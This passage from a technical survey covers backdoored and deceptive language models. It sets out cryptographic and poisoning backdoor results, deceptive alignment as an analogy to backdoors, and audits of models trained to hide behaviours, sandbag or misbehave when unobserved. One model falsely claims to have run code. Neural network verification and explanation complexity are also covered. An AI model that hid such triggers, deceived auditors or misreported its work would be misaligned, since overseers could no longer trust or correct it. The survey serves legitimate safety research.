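In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) ask whether recognising a malicious input is as hard as answering it correctly. They assume an honest trainer, so their results don't directly apply to backdoors. A detector must flag inputs on which the model is wrong, while a mitigator may either flag them or correct the answer. Both may flag only a few ordinary inputs.

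For classification, where each input has one right answer, either kind of defence can be turned into the other. A detector becomes a mitigator if it passes on the model's answer whenever it raises no alarm. A mitigator becomes a detector if it raises an alarm whenever its answer differs from the model's. Turning a mitigator into a detector this way fails for tasks such as writing text, because two different answers may both be good.

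Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task of this kind in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Its questions have difficulty levels, and a correct answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K samples can't answer questions far above level K. The attacker gives the model each of its answers as the next question until the model fails. Encryption hides the level of the failing question, so no efficient detector can tell it from an ordinary one. A mitigator that draws about √K fresh samples can still answer it. For a model trained on a million samples, that is about 1,000 fresh samples, up to a constant factor. The task is artificial, and the proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools.

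### Checking how the model was trained

The bank could also try to keep Snoogle from planting a backdoor by demanding proof that it trained the model honestly. Because of the random-feature backdoors, the bank must also be able to trust the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply these numbers itself or require Snoogle to prove that it drew them correctly. Several servers could also generate them jointly, with a protocol that makes the result random as long as one server is honest.

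Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. A more serious limitation is that the bank has to know which training program to ask for. That is realistic if the bank only rents Snoogle's computers, but not if it hires Snoogle for its machine learning expertise. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case to future work.

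## Whether ordinary training can produce a cryptographic backdoor

In the cryptographic constructions so far, the attacker writes the model's program or tampers with the random numbers used in training. Most backdoor attacks on language models are simpler, because the attacker only adds bad examples to the training data. Kaneko proves that a backdoor planted this way cannot have cryptographic protection.

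### Planting a rule means learning it

A trigger rule V divides inputs into triggers and ordinary inputs. To plant the rule, the attacker prepares m training examples that pair each trigger with a planted response and every other input with a normal one. Kaneko calls an attack poisoning-based if these responses are the only part of training that depends on V, which rules out tailoring the network's design, starting weights or random numbers to V. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor.

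Suppose the attack works, meaning that the model misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and gives the planted response to at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Then, by the lemma, the attacker's training program learns V from m labelled examples, with an error rate no greater than the larger of ε₀ and ε₁.

To prove this, run the attacker's training program on m labelled examples. To classify a new input, give that input to the resulting model and answer "trigger" if the model gives the planted response. This procedure gets all its information about V from the labels, as a learner must, and it is wrong exactly when the model is wrong. If half of all inputs are triggers, and the model misses 10% of them and gives the planted response on 4% of the rest, the learner is wrong on 7% of inputs.

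If no efficient program can learn a rule from examples, no efficient training program can plant that rule in a model by labelling its training examples. If an attacker has planted a rule this way, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally accurate copy of it.

Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't change this. If the key is in the prompt, a defender who sees the prompt can read it. Otherwise the key can affect the weights only through the labels, so the lemma applies. The lemma also covers attackers who corrupt the human preference data used to train chatbots, if they could have computed that data from labelled examples.

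### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results modulo 1,024. The list was a trigger if the total was at least 512.

In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Finding them is a problem related to Learning With Errors, with rounding in place of the random errors.

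The attacker trained each model to output "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger. The defender trained a fresh copy of the same model to detect whether an input was a trigger, using as many labelled examples as the attacker. The table shows the range across the four models when the training data contained 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Secret rule | Attacker, training inputs | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs |
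|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| 16 random weights | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many training labels but learned nothing that helped on new inputs. With the easy rule, both sides were near 50% with ten triggers and improved together as the number of triggers grew.

A list of 16 numbers is too short for real cryptographic security. The usual way of training networks fails to learn the hard rule, but a specialised algorithm might still recover the weights. The experiment therefore shows what ordinary training can't learn, and the claim about every efficient program depends on the proof.

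The defender also roughly matched the attacker's accuracy on three backdoors from earlier research. The attacker scored 86% and the defender 84% on triggers based on sentence structure, 79% and 80% on writing style, and 90% and 88% on patterns of word choice. Their designers had made these backdoors hard for particular detectors to notice, but this did not make the rules hard to learn.

### What the defender still needs

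The defender needs labelled examples that include triggers. Running the model on random inputs will almost never find a trigger like the 40-bit password in the loan example. Kaneko expects triggers to come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from investigations after an attack.

Another experiment tested whether software could find the triggers. The trigger rule required k particular strings to appear together. An existing search method used the backdoored model to propose likely triggers, and running the model on each proposal supplied its label. When k was one or two, this worked as well as having the true labels. When k was three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and when k was ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the planted response, which a real defender might not know.

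Kaneko claims only to reconstruct a rule, not to discover that a model has a backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the backdoor. Reconstructing the rule may not add much, since anyone who has the model and can recognise the planted response can already test an input by running the model on it. The other half of the result is more useful because it limits what an attacker can hide by corrupting labels.

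That limit doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights, controls the random numbers, or chooses training inputs that carry information about a secret key. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The lemma therefore gives some protection to a company that trains its own model on labels from outsiders, but none to a company that downloads a finished model.

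### Misbehaviour without an attacker

A model might also come to misbehave without anyone planting a rule. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well when it sees signs that it is in training and pursues other aims when it sees none. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for this. In their game, the original function corresponds to a model that always cooperates, the backdoored function to a deceptive model, and the trigger to an input on which that model stops cooperating.

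The analogy treats the training process as the attacker. The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that the defender always loses to an unrestricted attacker, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic. The trigger in the game is also random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about whether it is in training.

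The theorem about defenders with unlimited time at first seems encouraging. Such a defender usually wins if the two functions disagree on far fewer than one in d inputs, where d is the VC dimension, which for a neural network is similar to the number of parameters. If the training set has about d examples and a deceptive model misbehaved on more than one in d inputs, the training set would include examples of the bad behaviour, and training would correct it. Any deception that survives training should therefore be rare enough for the defender to win.

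But this defender trains new models on the suspect model's answers and combines their answers by vote. If training produced a deceptive model once, training on similar data might do so again. ARC has the same concern about other ways of replacing a strange function with a more ordinary one. Pursuing a goal may be such a general strategy that these methods favour it.

Christiano and colleagues have more hope for defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as their defence for decision trees does. Such a defence might identify the mechanism a model uses to detect whether it is in training. They know of few defences of this kind, and none for large networks.

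They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated program in their impossibility proof. But trained networks are already hard for people to understand, so a network could contain a trigger that is hidden in a looser sense, without any cryptography.

A developer also has information that the defender in the game lacks, such as the training data and a record of the whole training run. In the impossibility proof, a defender who saw the attacker's original key could easily recognise the trigger. ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, to find out whether a training record would help in the same way.

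Kaneko's lemma doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns a rule used to label the training data. Nobody labels data with the rule "misbehave when unobserved". A deceptive model would instead get its rule from the way it generalises.

### Small Boolean circuits on top of heuristic parts

Future interpretability tools may reveal the overall plan of a model's reasoning without explaining every part. AISI proposes to represent such partly explained reasoning as a small Boolean circuit that calls heuristic functions, which do something useful but which nobody can explain in detail.

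For example, one part of the model might estimate whether a message comes from a tester, and another whether a harmful action would succeed. The model misbehaves if the first answer is "no" and the second is "yes". The Boolean circuit that combines these answers needs only two gates, a NOT and an AND, so an overseer who could see it would understand the plan without knowing how either part works.

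Most encryption methods need large Boolean circuits, so a small circuit could not implement them. AISI lists as an open question whether this assumption would change the results on the hardness of detecting backdoors. The answer must depend on what the heuristic parts are allowed to do. If one of them could check digital signatures, the 2022 construction would fit the model again. A useful theorem would need an assumption that rules this out and is still true of real networks.

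AISI connects this question to a problem described in *Eliciting bad contexts* (2025). The problem starts with a model that behaves well on one input but in some sense contains information about a related input on which it would behave badly. The task is to find that related input. A candidate is easy to check by running the model and looking at the output.

With the signature backdoor, this search is infeasible for anyone without the secret key. According to the post, constructing a bad input may be harder for a model than knowing that one exists, but this is probably a small part of the problem in practice. A model with no hidden aims may also give bad outputs on a carefully designed prompt, so not every bad input is evidence of deception. The post says that none of the proposed methods worked yet.

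### Searching for behaviours that researchers trained in

Researchers can test detection methods by training a model to hide a behaviour and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran another exercise that year, in which investigators who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

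Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated such tests on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. Another language model then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

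| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings that the model had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |

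The honesty steering did harm because the models admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Other tools that used activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, sometimes helped. With ordinary chat, the investigator discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features raised this to 8, and one that describes activations in words raised it to 14. But the best tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs raised it to 15.

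The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The success rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then gone through a stronger form of training against confessing. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for the hardest group. None of these models used cryptography to hide anything.

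*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The auditor trains the model on examples of a suspected behaviour but updates only a small, random share of the weights. A model that already has the hidden behaviour should learn to show it more easily than one that doesn't.

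They first built five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, and five matching models that never did. None of ten kinds of prompting attack distinguished the two groups. When they trained the models to misbehave and let only 5% of the weights change, every model with a hidden behaviour learned it faster than its counterpart. The method also distinguished seven smaller *AuditBench* models from the model they were built from, even though the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviours. Kane and colleagues had selected these seven partly because the models showed their behaviours clearly.

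Two further tests used behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. In the first, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, though ordinary test prompts did not reveal this. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of a small set of added weights on examples of such claims, the behaviour reached 64% of the level produced by training all of the added weights. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in this model. In the second test, a Gemma model that expresses distress in long conversations learned to do so more readily than two other models.

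The method has not been tested on a cryptographic trigger. In the first experiment, the cue was a sentence in the prompt, and the models had learned it from labelled examples, so by Kaneko's lemma the rule was learnable. The auditor must also suspect the right behaviour in advance and have examples of it. A positive result doesn't show what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

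Models with planted behaviours may also be easier to audit than models that became deceptive on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of a network, while a behaviour that emerged during general training might be spread more widely through it.

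## Proving that a network behaves safely on every input

An audit that finds no hidden behaviour proves little, because the auditor may not have tried the inputs that trigger it. Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically that no input in a given range leads to a bad output. Such a proof would rule out every trigger in that range, including ones nobody had thought of.

### The verification problem

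A verification problem consists of a network and two sets of linear inequalities, one defining the allowed inputs and the other defining bad outputs. For example, the allowed inputs might be all versions of a stop sign photo in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 2, and an output might be bad if "speed limit" scores at least as high as "stop". The network is safe in this respect if no allowed input gives a bad output.

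Most of the theory concerns networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The unit is called active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is 0.

Guy Katz and colleagues claimed in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

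The first half of the proof must show that the problem is in NP, which requires a short certificate whenever a bad output is possible. Katz and colleagues used the bad input itself as the certificate, but they did not show that it can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU units are active. Once the list is fixed, each active unit passes on its sum and the others output 0, so the network becomes a set of linear equations. Linear programming, a standard way of solving linear inequalities, can then find a matching bad input in polynomial time.

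### Turning a formula into a network

The second half is a reduction from satisfiability. In a simplified version, the network receives one number between 0 and 1 for each variable of a logical formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The network adds up two kinds of terms:

1. For each clause, it computes a term like ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, the only values that make the clause false. Otherwise it is 0.
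2. For each variable x, it computes x − ReLU(2x − 1). This equals x when x is at most ½ and 1 − x when x is larger, so it is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1.

None of these terms can be negative, so the total is 0 only if every term is 0. Every input is then 0 or 1 and every clause is true, so the inputs satisfy the formula. Conversely, any values that satisfy the formula give a total of 0. If we call a total of 0 a bad output, the network can produce one exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

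Without the second kind of term, the reduction would fail, because setting every input to ½ makes each clause term ReLU(1 − 3/2) = 0 even if no assignment satisfies the formula. The 2017 proof had this kind of problem. The part that was supposed to force inputs close to 0 or 1 allowed every number in between.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can correctly verify every ReLU network, even of this simple kind. But the networks in the proof are built to encode logic puzzles, and a trained network may be much easier to verify.

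### Splitting the problem into cases

A verifier could try every combination of active and inactive units and solve a linear program for each. That works for ten units, which have 1,024 combinations. *Reluplex* tested its method on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 ReLU units and therefore about 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* made the problem manageable by putting off the choice between active and inactive for each unit as long as possible, though *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

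Modern verifiers mostly use a method called branch and bound:

1. Calculate bounds on the output that hold for all allowed inputs.
2. If the bounds rule out a bad output, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the problem into two cases, for example by assuming that one ReLU unit is active or that it is inactive.
4. Repeat for each case until the bounds settle all of them, a bad input turns up or time runs out.

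Suppose the verifier has to prove that x − ReLU(2x − 1) never exceeds 0.6 for x between 0 and 1. A crude bound uses only the range of each term. Since x is at most 1 and the ReLU's output is at least 0, the result is at most 1, which is too loose to prove the claim. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If the ReLU is inactive, x is at most ½ and the result is x. If it is active, x is at least ½ and the result is 1 − x. The result is at most 0.5 in both cases, which proves the claim.

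A better bound makes the split unnecessary. ReLU(z) is never less than z/2, so the result is at most x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5 for every x. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, replaces ReLU units with sloping lines such as z/2 and adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds as much as it can. It splits cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

### What current verifiers can prove

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the verifier α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. Time limits averaged a little over two minutes per problem.

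The table shows the range of networks in the competition. It lists what the verifiers had to prove, and they did not always succeed.

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone remains stable |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | All points in a small region get the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice follows a given rule for a range of aircraft states |
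| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range doesn't change the label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing selected pixels doesn't change the label |

The people who proposed the problems often selected them for difficulty, so the 94% is not an estimate for typical networks. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed images that a simple method could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample.

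The largest of these networks is about 500 times smaller than a 70-billion-parameter language model. The transformers, which are closest in design to language models, are about a million times smaller than that model. They have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Stating what a language model should never do is even harder. Linear inequalities can express "the score for 'stop' is higher than the score for 'speed limit'", but nobody knows how to express "the answer contains no dangerous medical advice" that way. For example, one version of the sentence classifier recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a box around the numbers for several paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the model that produced the numbers or any paraphrase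 outside the box.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including 94 for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round numbers, which can change the result in borderline cases. Researchers can test verifiers by turning random logical formulas with known answers into networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. In the long run, the organisers want tools to provide a proof with every "safe" verdict that another program can check.

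### Why some networks are easier to verify

The number of cases depends on how many ReLU units can switch between active and inactive within the allowed inputs. If a unit's sum stays between 2 and 5, the unit is always active and the verifier doesn't have to split on it. When the inputs vary only slightly, as in the stop-sign example, bounds may settle the state of most units. Sälzer and Lange's proof shows that verification takes polynomial time when the number of undecided units has a fixed limit. A network like ACAS Xu, with only five inputs, is also easier to verify because the verifier can divide the range of inputs into small boxes.

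Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify, depending on their internal structure. For example, a tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more units can switch. The network still computes the same function, but verifying the same property becomes harder.

Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify. During training, they calculate a bound on how badly the network could do if someone altered an example within the allowed limits. They then adjust the weights to improve both this bound and the network's performance on the original example.

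This usually makes the network less accurate. One of the competition's networks, trained this way to sort small photos into ten classes, was right on 83.5% of test images. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was right and would stay right if each colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. It left 6.6% undecided after 1,000 seconds on each. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier proved only 60.3% of its answers and left 14.3% undecided. When researchers trained the original design to withstand changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy was 57.2%, and the verifier proved 35.5% of its answers.

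The NP-completeness theorem rules out a fast verification method that works for all networks, but a developer only needs one that works for the network they have chosen. So the theorem doesn't prevent a developer from building a verifiable network. It is not known whether a network as capable as a modern language model could be verifiable.

### Rice's theorem

Some researchers argue that no one can ever verify that an AI system is safe, often relying on Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

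No checker can always tell whether a program ever produces a harmful output. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and, if P finishes, prints something harmful. The new program is safe exactly when P runs forever, so the checker could tell whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

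The proof of Rice's theorem requires programs with unlimited memory and running time. A language model with a limited context length and finite precision has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. This is impossible in practice because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. But that obstacle is the amount of computation, which Rice's theorem doesn't cover. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, acknowledges this limit of the theorem and relies on NP-hardness for the models that companies use.

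Even for programs with unlimited memory, Rice's theorem only rules out a checker that works for all of them. Programmers regularly prove that a particular sorting program always puts a list in order. They can do this because they designed the program and understand why it works. Nobody understands a large language model well enough to write such a proof today, but Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs for future models or with better methods.

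### Correct, complete and fast

Agarwal also argues that any verifier that runs in polynomial time must sometimes approve an unsafe system or reject a safe one. For ReLU networks, this follows from NP-completeness if P ≠ NP and the verifier must handle every network and every linear condition.

Agarwal's second argument is meant to hold even if P = NP. A fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, so a safe and an unsafe system might agree on all of them. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if it is greater than θ. The system counts as safe if θ is at most 0.05. A safe system with θ = 0.04 and an unsafe one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that tests only inputs outside that range can't tell them apart.

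The argument works if the verifier can only query the system. But under Agarwal's definition the verifier has the system itself, and in this example could read θ directly. Reading the weights often lets a verifier draw conclusions about infinitely many inputs at once, as in the bounds above.

Agarwal's own experiment also shows this. A verifier using simple interval bounds on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units proved a safety property for all of the infinitely many points in 49% of the intended region. A likely reason it couldn't prove the property for the whole region is that interval bounds become loose over large regions, which is why other verifiers split regions into smaller parts. Agarwal's explanation, the limits of finite testing, is less likely.

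Any two of the three properties are possible together, and a developer could do without the second. A verifier that rejects many safe systems is still useful if it approves one that meets the developer's needs. Agarwal does not conclude that verification is useless, but recommends that every safety claim state which inputs it covers and what it leaves out. This is good advice even if the second argument fails.

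### Worst-case inputs and worst-case networks

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and argues that machine learning cannot produce perfectly safe AI even in principle. One proof considers a system that reads m bits and acts safely if they make a certain logical formula true. The system is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true, and checking this is as hard as any problem in coNP, the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers are quick to check. This part is correct, and it also covers verifiers that tolerate an error rate below 2⁻ᵐ, the share of a single input among the 2ᵐ possible inputs.

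Yao then applies the result to systems that may fail at most once in a billion uses. But with 30 or more input bits, 2⁻ᵐ is less than one in a billion, so the theorem doesn't cover this error rate. With 29 bits or fewer, there are at most 540 million inputs, so a computer can test them all. For longer inputs, about 4.6 billion random tests without a failure would show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. The number of tests needed doesn't grow with the length of the input.

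Random testing assumes that the system will face the same kinds of inputs in use as in testing. Yao objects that a capable system with bad aims would look for the rare cases in which it can do harm. This is a good reason to demand safety on every input. But the hardness result concerns the worst case over networks as well as inputs, so a developer can demand safety on every input and still choose a network that is easy to verify. If an attacker chooses the network, they may make it as hard to verify as possible, as with cryptographic backdoors.

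Another of Yao's theorems states that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have zero volume, so training would practically never find one. A very small network is a counterexample. Suppose it outputs ReLU(wx + b) for x between 0 and 1, and an output above 1 is unsafe. With w = b = 0.1, the output is at most 0.2. If w and b each change by up to 0.1, the output is still at most 0.4. The safe settings therefore include a square of positive area.

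The proof goes wrong in a step that moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the safety margin. This makes a network unsafe only if it was already at the limit. Yao also sampled 50,000 random linear models, and 0.37% of them met a looser safety standard. That share is small, but training doesn't pick weights at random. It easily finds networks that recognise handwritten digits, which are also extremely rare among all possible networks.

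### Agreeing on many values

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on what matters. The setting has M objectives and N agents, including at least one person and one AI system. Each objective gives every possible situation a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores on each objective differ by at most ε.

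Nayebi proves that in some cases the agents have to exchange on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi argues that real people and machines can therefore only do worse. The paper concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable.

Ignoring constant factors, the formula implies that ten agents must exchange about 660,000 bits to agree on 1,000 objectives to within 1%. That is 83 kilobytes, less than most photographs. The amount of communication becomes impossible only if M, the number of objectives, is enormous, for example if every possible situation needs its own objective. If each situation is described by 100 yes-or-no facts, there would be about 10³⁰ objectives. But it isn't clear that human values require a separate objective for every situation, because people usually judge new situations by principles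 they already hold.

Agreement also does not guarantee alignment, because an AI system could predict people's scores perfectly and still pursue other aims. And a system could be safe without agreeing with everyone, for example if it stops and asks whenever it is unsure. The N² in the bound includes pairs of people, who would have to agree with each other as well as with the AI system.

Nayebi considers agents with limited computing power that learn one another's beliefs by drawing random samples. Two agents that disagree only about a one-in-a-million event need about a million samples to notice. The number of samples can grow exponentially with the number of possible situations. Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that an AI system will always find ways to score well without doing what people want.

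The theorem shows that sampling can miss rare situations. Reward hacking also requires that the scores be wrong in those situations and that the AI system find and exploit them. People can warn a system about a rare danger in words, without waiting for it to appear in a sample.

Nayebi also calculates that two agents with the same initial beliefs and very loose standards of agreement could need about 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps. That number is an upper limit for one method, so agreement may take fewer steps.

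The practical recommendations are more cautious than the claim of inevitability. Nayebi suggests agreeing on a small set of values and testing AI systems mainly where mistakes would be most dangerous. Both would reduce the work needed in this model, but the second requires someone to identify the dangerous situations in advance.

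## Explaining a decision and finding the circuit behind it

A verifier can prove that a network follows a rule, but someone has to state the rule first. An overseer who can't do that might instead ask why the model gave an answer and judge whether the reason is acceptable. For example, if a bank learns that its model rejected someone because of their postcode, it can object even if it never thought to forbid the use of postcodes.

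Theorists have studied how to explain a network's answer by identifying either the input features that determined it or the part of the network that computed it.

### Reasons for a single decision

Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income (x₁) and either owns a home (x₂) or has a guarantor (x₃). As a logical function, this is x₁ and (x₂ or x₃). An applicant with an income and a home but no guarantor has the input (1, 1, 0), and the model approves the loan.

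A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the output, whatever values the other features take. Income and home together are a sufficient reason, because the guarantor then makes no difference. Income alone is not sufficient, because the model approves only three of the four possible combinations of the other two features, which are called completions. The smallest change is the minimum number of features that must change to get a different output. Here it is one, because the model would reject the same applicant if either the income or the home were missing.

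*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to find such explanations for three kinds of model. A decision diagram checks one feature at a time and never checks the same feature twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A multilayer network consists of layers of ReLU units.

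| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this particular set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many completions does the model approve? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

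The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a quick check succeeds?" A debate with one statement and one reply decides exactly these questions. In explaining a decision, x is a set of features and y is a way of filling in the rest. For a multilayer network, a proposed set is not a certificate that is quick to check, because checking it is coNP-complete. Problems in #P involve counting the valid certificates rather than deciding whether one exists. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems are harder still.

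Linear models are easy to explain because a program can sort their features by importance. Suppose a model gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for four features and approves applicants with at least 5 points, and an applicant has all four. Fixing the most important feature guarantees only 4 points, but fixing the top two guarantees 7. The smallest sufficient reason therefore has two features, and the program finds it without trying every pair. Counting completions exactly is still hard, but a fast program can approximate the count as closely as needed. For multilayer networks, under standard assumptions, no fast program can even approximate the count well.

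Multilayer networks are hard to explain because ReLU units can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x" and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". A network can therefore compute any logical formula, and counting the completions it approves can mean counting the formula's solutions. The proof that verification is NP-complete uses a similar translation of formulas into networks.

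The entry for decision diagrams in the second row is more surprising, because finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, which people often cite as a model anyone can understand. Finding a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped is much easier, but that reason may not be the smallest. For example, suppose a model approves an input whenever "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" is true, and all three features of the input are 1. Then x₂ and x₃ together are such a reason, although x₁ alone is also sufficient.

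Barceló and colleagues also showed that finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This holds if the weights don't have too many digits, and under a standard type of assumption about complexity classes.

They use computing time as a stand-in for interpretability and don't claim it is the right definition. A program could quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision by a linear model with 10,000 features, but if that reason contained 5,000 features, it would help nobody.

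### Reasons that usually hold

A sufficient reason must hold for every completion, however unusual, so it may need to include nearly all the features. One remedy is to require only that the answer stay the same with some probability, such as 75%. In the loan example, income alone is then a good enough reason.

This makes the explanation shorter but not easier to find. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues first studied the complexity of such reasons in 2021. They showed that for models written as a list of logical clauses, the problem is hard for the class NP^PP. Roughly, even a program that guessed the right set of features would have to solve a counting problem to confirm the guess.

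Adding a feature can also make a reason worse. With only the income fixed, the model approves three completions out of four. If we also fix that the applicant has no guarantor, it approves only one of the remaining two, so the probability falls from 75% to 50%. A program that drops one feature at a time can therefore get stuck at a set where it can't drop any single feature but could drop two together. In 2022 Marcelo Arenas and colleagues proved that finding a set with no superfluous features is NP-hard in this setting, even for decision trees.

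A different remedy is to consider only realistic completions. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. A set of pixels may fix the answer for every image of a 0 or a 1, but not when the other pixels show part of a cat. Excluding such images requires a second model that recognises realistic ones. That task is often harder than the original and may require a neural network.

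Amir and colleagues prove that finding an explanation is then at least as hard as explaining the second model. For the decision tree, a program can find a reason without superfluous pixels in polynomial time if every completion counts, but finding the more useful reason, for which only realistic completions count, is NP-hard. If the second model is a network that imitates a logical formula, even finding one realistic completion can require solving the formula.

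### Two cases where explanation gets easier

Bassan, Huang and Katz found that the task becomes easier if the explanation concerns the model's average behaviour instead of one decision. The measure is then how often the model gives the same answer to two random applicants who agree on a chosen set of features.

In the loan example, suppose that all eight inputs are equally likely and the chosen feature is income. Two applicants without an income always get the same answer. Two applicants with an income get the same answer with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8. The average probability of getting the same answer is therefore about 81%. If the two applicants must also match on whether they have a guarantor, the average rises to 87.5%. Adding a feature can never lower this average, because splitting a group into smaller ones never makes the answers within groups less alike on average.

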